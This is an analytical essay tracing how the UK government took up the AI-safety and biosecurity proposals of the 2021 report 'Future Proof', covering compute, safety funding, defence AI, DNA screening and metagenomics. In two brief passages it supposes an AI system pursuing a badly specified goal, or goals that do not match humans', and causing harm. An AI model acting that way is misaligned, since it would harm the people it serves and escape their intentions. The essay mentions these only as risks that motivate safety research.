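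The Ministry left the job with the existing authority, which would "examine how AI capability can be assured in future". In November 2024 the Ministry published a Joint Service Publication on dependable AI. It also made a senior officer in each large part of the organisation responsible for putting its AI ethics into practice. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) contains these officers' assessments of their own progress. Ord and colleagues got something like the rulebook they wanted and some of the accountability, but not the specialist regulator. An independent regulator would be better placed to tell a commander that a system wasn't ready, because the officers who report on progress work for the organisation that wants to use the system.

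### Free compute

Many of the breakthroughs in machine learning by 2021 had needed more computing power than a university could afford. Ord and colleagues thought this was pushing research towards short-term aims. Their remedy was the £35 million-a-year pool of free or subsidised computing power for research on AI safety or on socially beneficial uses such as medical diagnosis and cutting carbon emissions.

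*Future Proof* acknowledged that the US Congress had already asked a task force to study a National AI Research Resource. In its 2021 strategy, the British government promised to review the country's compute needs. According to its *Our Work*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience sent evidence to the Future of Compute Review in August 2022. The review recommended a public AI Research Resource in March 2023, and the government said that year it would spend £300 million on it. The largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with more than 5,000 specialised chips.

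This is the clearest case of adoption among the costed research proposals, but *Future Proof* would have reserved the compute for safety and social benefit. The AI Research Resource supports AI research in general, including work that only makes AI more capable, although the AI Security Institute got priority access to part of it.

The original proposal suggested, among other uses, building open-source alternatives to commercial models. These would let more people study AI and would weaken the hold of a few companies, but they would also let more people misuse AI, because a developer can't take back a model that anyone can download. Ord and colleagues listed misuse and the concentration of power as risks in the same report, but did not discuss what to do when reducing one increases the other. By the spring of 2024, the Centre was working on how misuse should affect policy on open models.

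### Funding for safety research

*Future Proof* recommended more money for technical research on AI safety, without giving an amount. It named four areas:

- Alignment research looks for ways to train an AI so that it learns the goals people intend. A capable system that pursues a badly specified goal could do harm while doing exactly what its training rewarded.
- Robustness is about getting a system to behave as intended in situations unlike its training, including ones that an attacker has designed to fool it.
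- Interpretability research looks inside a system to find out how it reaches its outputs, which may show when it is likely to fail.
- Assurance means having strong evidence that a system is robust. Engineers have methods for this with ordinary software, but these typically don't work on deep learning, in which a network learns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

Ord and colleagues suggested three routes for the money: the Alan Turing Institute, the new Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and a research hub at Southampton University. ARIA later started a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, that closely fits the fourth area. It aims to give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. The AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025, and by February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million with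 help from partners including OpenAI.

The government has therefore adopted this proposal, though almost any increase would count, because *Future Proof* never said how much was enough. Ord and colleagues had complained that spending on safety was far below private spending on making AI more capable. It still is, and £27 million would pay for only a small part of a leading company's computing.

### The Centre's claims of influence

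The Centre's best-documented claim of influence on AI policy concerns defence. A week after the defence strategy came out, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues wrote in *The UK Defence AI Strategy* that they had given feedback on parts of earlier drafts and had been working with the Ministry on how to reduce the risks. They welcomed several commitments that they said reflected their recommendations. Whittlestone was by then at the Centre, five of the other six authors were at the Cambridge centre, and the sixth was Anderljung, so any credit belongs to all three organisations.

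Almost any adviser would have recommended most of the commitments they listed, such as the Ministry's promises to use AI responsibly, test it in new ways and promote good practice abroad. But the Ministry also promised to take a broad view of threats, "considering extreme and even existential risks which may arise". That language is unusual for a defence ministry but typical of people who study existential risk. Such people had commented on the drafts, and they quite likely helped to get the phrase in or keep it there.

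Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, made a stronger claim when it recommended the Centre to donors in August 2023. It said that the Ministry had adopted many of the Centre's recommendations, and it listed the strategy among the policy changes to which the Centre had contributed. The profile is not independent support, because its evidence was the Centre's own post, which used the weaker phrase "reflect our recommendations".

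The UK Ministry of Defence had other strong influences. It had developed its ethical principles with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, according to *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), by that body's successor, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The Ministry said the consultation took over 18 months and involved more than 100 experts, so it probably began before *Future Proof* came out. The Ministry also had an ethics panel of academics, officers, officials and people from industry, and listed none of them as belonging to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. But the panel had no part in the policies on autonomous weapons or AI safety, the subjects that Centre cared about most. The consultation is a good explanation for the ethical principles but a weaker one for the words about existential risk.

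The Ministry left out some of what Whittlestone and colleagues had asked for, including consideration of the three lines of defence and a panel on extreme risks from military AI. They also thought its existing safety rules would often be inadequate for modern AI, and wanted it to name some red lines in advance. The Ministry had argued that early limits would be arbitrary and soon out of date. It compared AI to electricity, which engineers make safe during design without first debating whether to use it. The comparison is weak, because engineers can predict what a current will do in a circuit, and the Ministry itself listed unpredictability as one of the main problems with AI. The Centre had less influence over this basic approach than over the wording.

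Some effective altruists have also credited *Future Proof* with the passage in the *National AI Strategy* about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what a human mind can. In that passage, the UK government wrote that it took seriously the long-term risk of such AI having goals that did not match those of humans. The timing fits, since the strategy came out less than four months after the report. But the government gave the AI Council, its panel of outside advisers, the central role in gathering evidence. It also cited a 2016 magazine article on existential risk from AI, so the argument had been available to officials for years. The Centre may well have helped, but there isn't enough evidence to say how much.

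ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, cannot have influenced either strategy. The large sums came after its release. Within a year the government had announced the taskforce, the AI Research Resource and the AI Safety Institute, and had hosted an international summit on AI safety. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience itself links the government's progress on resilience to Covid-19 and to advances such as ChatGPT. Tony Blair and William Hague, better-known advocates who had once led opposing parties, also called for urgent action in the Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose*.

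The Centre's early work probably mattered more for the ideas and people it made available to officials once ministers became interested. Several of the ideas were already written down, some with prices. Leung, one of the people behind them, moved into government as chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. There she could do far more about AI safety than *Future Proof* had asked anyone to do, though she might have got the job even if the Centre had never existed.

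## The early work on biosecurity

Three researchers contributed to the biosecurity section of *Future Proof*. Cassidy Nelson, who sat on the Centre's board, and Gregory Lewis jointly led the biosecurity group at the Future of Humanity Institute. Piers Millett, a senior research fellow there, later told a UK parliamentary committee that he had spent much of his career working for the United Nations on the treaty that bans biological weapons.

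Ord and colleagues argued that a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack could be even worse than Covid-19. Ord himself estimated that natural pandemics had a one in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. He put the chance for engineered pandemics at one in 30, more than 300 times higher.

### Accidents, attacks and the last war

Scientists have already caused outbreaks by accident. In *Proposal for a New UK National Institute for Biological Security*, Nelson and Lewis (2020) cited a 2007 foot and mouth outbreak that came from a British laboratory, and the last known cases of smallpox and SARS, which people also caught from laboratory work. They also suspected that the 1977 influenza pandemic had a human origin, because the virus closely resembled strains from the 1950s.

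There is less evidence about attacks. In *Integrated Review*, a submission to the government's call for evidence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2020) pointed out that the Soviet Union had employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons after signing the treaty against them, and that terrorists had tried to get such weapons. But no attack has caused a pandemic, so the claim that one could be worse than Covid-19 depends on what biotechnology might soon make possible.

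Ord and colleagues found it "striking and disappointing" that the Integrated Review of March 2021 barely mentioned these dangers while giving much more space to nuclear weapons. The review did predict that terrorists would probably carry out a successful chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack by 2030, but this alarming forecast grouped biological attacks with the other three kinds.

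They also warned the government against "fighting the last war", because planning only for another natural outbreak like Covid-19 would repeat the earlier mistake of planning only for influenza. The warning is fair, but it applies more to prevention than to response. Vaccine factories and protective equipment are useful whatever the source of a disease, but they can't prevent a laboratory leak.

Officials have since taken part in Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history. According to the UK government's progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), the organisers invented a new enterovirus and kept the details secret from the participants. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can cause meningitis or paralysis.

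### One body for every biological threat

*Future Proof* proposed a National Centre for Biosecurity, at a cost of £1 million a year, to prepare for biological threats of every origin. It would have four priorities:

- countering biological weapons, and treating them as a security problem comparable to nuclear weapons
- developing defences, especially "pathogen-blind" tests that can find a disease nobody was looking for
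- promoting responsible biotechnology around the world
- building up British expertise in biosecurity and getting the experts to work together.

The list comes almost word for word from the 2020 proposal by Nelson and Lewis, who called the body a National Institute for Biological Security and placed it just outside government.

The budget was small for so much work. In January 2021 Ord had estimated that a six-person biosecurity unit in the health department would cost £514,000 a year, so £1 million might pay for about a dozen people. They could advise and coordinate but not develop new tests themselves.

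The government had also just turned down a similar idea, a "dedicated national centre for biosecurity", which Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy had called for in December 2020. Nelson, O'Brien and colleagues had written a submission for the committee's earlier inquiry into infectious diseases and bioweapons. In its reply of March 2021, the government agreed that Britain needed an enduring approach and said it was working out who should be responsible. Ord and colleagues suggested that the new UK Health Security Agency could take on the work instead. The agency was much better suited to detecting outbreaks than to countering foreign weapons programmes.

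The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023) promised a dedicated minister, who would report to Parliament, and a coordination unit in the Cabinet Office. A senior official would oversee delivery until 2030, according to Johnson, in *UK to Launch Biothreats Radar*. Nine government bodies share the lead on the strategy's 15 outcomes. For example, the Health Security Agency leads on surveillance, and the Ministry of Defence leads on tracing where a pathogen came from. The government therefore adopted the proposal in part, making someone answerable for the whole subject without giving all the work to a single body.

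McFadden (2024), the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, told Parliament that the new Labour government had adopted its predecessor's strategy. Outside opinion on delivery is mixed. The Tony Blair Institute wanted ministers to speed up delivery urgently, while King's College London's *Britain's biological security strategy* judged that delivery had mostly matched the strategy's ambitions.

The government has also announced more than £1.83 billion for a Network of National Biosecurity Centres. The money is for sites at Weybridge, Porton Down and Harwell, and more than half of it goes to Weybridge, which specialises in animal health. These sites will improve Britain's science, whereas *Future Proof* used a similar name for a small body that would set strategy.

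### A prize for clinical metagenomics

An ordinary test looks for a particular virus or bacterium, so a doctor has to suspect it first. With clinical metagenomics, a laboratory sequences all the genetic material in a patient's sample. Software then compares the results with a database of known pathogens and lists the closest matches. If the best match is close but not exact, the patient may be infected with a new relative of a known pathogen.

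Ord and colleagues put the cost at about £100 a sample and expected that doctors would one day be able to send in a sample from any patient they couldn't diagnose. They wrote that for Covid-19 the method would have "immediately shown" that the closest match was SARS, and that the virus was different enough to be new. *Future Proof* made a small error by describing only DNA sequencing. Coronaviruses carry their genes in RNA, and Ord's January paper had correctly included both DNA and RNA.

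The claim about Covid-19 is right about the technology but exaggerates how much Britain would have gained from it. Chinese scientists identified the virus by sequencing it, and they published its genome before Britain confirmed its first case. The technology would have been more useful to British hospitals in February 2020, when they might have used it to find infected patients who had no link to China and whom nobody had thought to test.

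The £3 million prize would go to the first group to build an interface that turned raw sequencing data into "potentially clinically relevant results". This standard is loose enough that a fairly weak program might meet it. For a national service, hospitals would still need equipment, trained staff and money for the tests. £3 million would buy 30,000 tests at £100 each.

Ord and colleagues also wrote, without citing a source, that prizes tend to be about ten times as cost-effective as traditional research projects. They argued that competitors overestimate their chances of winning and also value the prestige, so they spend more on research than the prize alone would justify. A prize could therefore be good value for the government even if the research is expensive overall. If ten teams each spend £3 million to win a £3 million prize, the research costs £30 million in total, and nine of the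 teams may have duplicated the work of the tenth. Prizes work best when the sponsor can say exactly what would count as success, and *Future Proof* did not specify this.

The government has put the technology into hospitals. By July 2026, 18 NHS sites were setting up services for patients with severe respiratory illness; the target was up to 30 hospital trusts. Diagnosis took seven hours on average, while standard tests take two to three days. Eight large hospital sites were also sending data to a national platform. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the platform received about 900 samples and detected microbes suspected of causing disease in over 90% of them.

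These results are good for the patients, but they don't show that the system would catch a new pathogen early, and 900 samples in six months is very few for a whole country. Bostrom and Ord had wanted nationwide use within five years, or by about the end of 2025.

### The leadership council

Biotechnology is often "dual use", meaning that the same knowledge can help people make a medicine or a weapon. Ord and colleagues wanted a Biosecurity Leadership Council in which government, universities and companies would develop policy together. A liaison officer would build relationships between biologists, the police and the intelligence agencies, as an official in the United States already did. Together, the council and the officer would cost £1 million a year. Ord had earlier priced the officer and a budget for meetings at £318,000, which leaves about £680,000 for the council, with no breakdown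 of how it would be spent.

In its 2023 strategy, the government promised a council with almost exactly this name. It set up the council that year and later renamed it the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, according to the *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025). The panel's members come from industry, universities and think tanks, and it had met six times by July 2025. The new name fits the strategy's call for "proportionate and pro-innovation" ways of managing risk. The panel gives biotechnology experts a regular way to advise policymakers, but it does less to connect scientists with the security services, which was the original purpose. The 2025 report lists no liaison officer.

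### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from specialist companies, and some can make it themselves on desktop machines. Nearly all of this DNA is for legitimate science. Companies that screen orders check that the customer is genuine and that the sequence does not come from a dangerous pathogen. *Future Proof* recommended that screening cover every order, including imports, under guidelines stricter than the industry's most common protocol.

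Ord and colleagues were less clear on whether screening should be a legal duty. They wrote that companies "should be required" to follow the guidelines, but later that Britain should push for regulation if self-regulation failed to cover everyone. They also called for regulation of DNA synthesis machines, but the only detail they gave was that exporters already needed a licence. The earlier papers went further. Bostrom wanted a few licensed companies to make DNA as a service, with no machines on open sale, and Ord suggested considering licences for amateur laboratories.

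Self-regulation has a weakness here because screening costs money and may delay orders. A company that skips it can therefore undercut competitors that screen, and malicious customers will look for such a company.

Ord had put the cost of screening at zero because it was a policy change. That might be nearly true for the Treasury, but companies would have to pay for the checks and somebody would have to enforce them. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cited a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefits for every £1 spent. This was probably the Centre's own cost-benefit study, published two months earlier. The ratio depends heavily on how often attacks would happen without screening, which nobody knows. Free screening tools have helped reduce costs, and Millett later took over setting up IBBIS, an international organisation that offers one.

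The government began with voluntary rules, publishing the *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* in 2024. The guidance applies to everyone who sells or uses synthetic DNA in the UK. In July 2025 the government kept open the option of making the guidance law. A year later it had surveyed how many organisations were following the guidance but had not decided whether to make it law, though it planned to look at options for legislation on the wider strategy.

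Pressure for binding rules grew in August 2026. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported that ministers were considering new biological weapons legislation, and that one option was to amend existing laws to require screening. Officials worried that AI could help people design dangerous pathogens. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had meanwhile chosen to disband the technology department, which had published the guidance. Five years after *Future Proof*, the government had accepted the case for screening but had not yet made it mandatory.

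The United States also has a gap, because its new policy covers only scientists with federal grants. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend screening to the rest.

### Research and its risks

*Future Proof* also asked for more money for applied biosecurity research. Ord and colleagues observed that the available responses to a new disease were either quick, like lockdowns, or highly effective, like vaccines, and they wanted research to develop responses that were both.

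The closest match is the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced in October 2026 to detect threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' share is largely computing and credits for using their own models, so it will probably cost them less than its stated value.

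The same part of *Future Proof* calls for caution over experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, known as gain-of-function research. Ord and colleagues accepted that such experiments can help scientists understand how a natural pandemic might get worse, but warned that a hostile group could misuse the findings and that the new pathogen could escape.

They did not say who should be more cautious or how. Bostrom had made more practical suggestions nine months earlier, including a national register of laboratory accidents and near misses. He also wanted funders to agree not to pay for any project that one of them had rejected on security grounds.

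The 2023 strategy noted that the risk of an accidental release was rising as more laboratories handled the most dangerous pathogens, and listed gain-of-function research as one reason for the increase in funding. By July 2026 UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, had updated its statement on research that people might misuse, with definitions and examples. The statement is a form of caution, but it applies only to the people and organisations the agency funds.

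### The Centre's influence on policy

The best evidence of the Centre's influence on biosecurity comes from after the 2023 strategy. *Report launch*, by Nelson and Rose, describes a workshop on DNA screening that the Centre ran for the technology department that October. Nelson was by then working for the Centre. The department published its guidance the following year.

Vallance (2026), a minister, confirmed in *Genetics*, a written parliamentary answer, that the technology department regularly engaged with the Centre, which was a member of the advisory panel. The department had invited the Centre to present its cost-benefit study to the panel in January 2026. So the Centre had a seat on the successor to the council that *Future Proof* had proposed. But Vallance did not credit the Centre with any change in policy, and he did not promise compulsory screening.

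Public confirmation that the Centre shaped the 2023 strategy itself is hard to find. The council's name suggests that officials had seen the proposal, but they could have found it in Bostrom's submission, and the proposal was modelled on an existing government council on synthetic biology. Others also wanted better coordination. The parliamentary committee had asked for a national centre before *Future Proof* came out, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk asked for a coordinating body in its *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry*.

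A closer match appears in McFadden's foreword to the 2025 progress report, where he wrote that metagenomic sequencing could identify "new, unexpected pathogens in the first few patients who become infected". *Future Proof* had used the same words in 2021. The wording may have reached him through another document, but it probably started with Nelson, Lewis and Millett, who all worked at the Future of Humanity Institute when they contributed to *Future Proof*. The institute deserves at least as much credit as the Centre.
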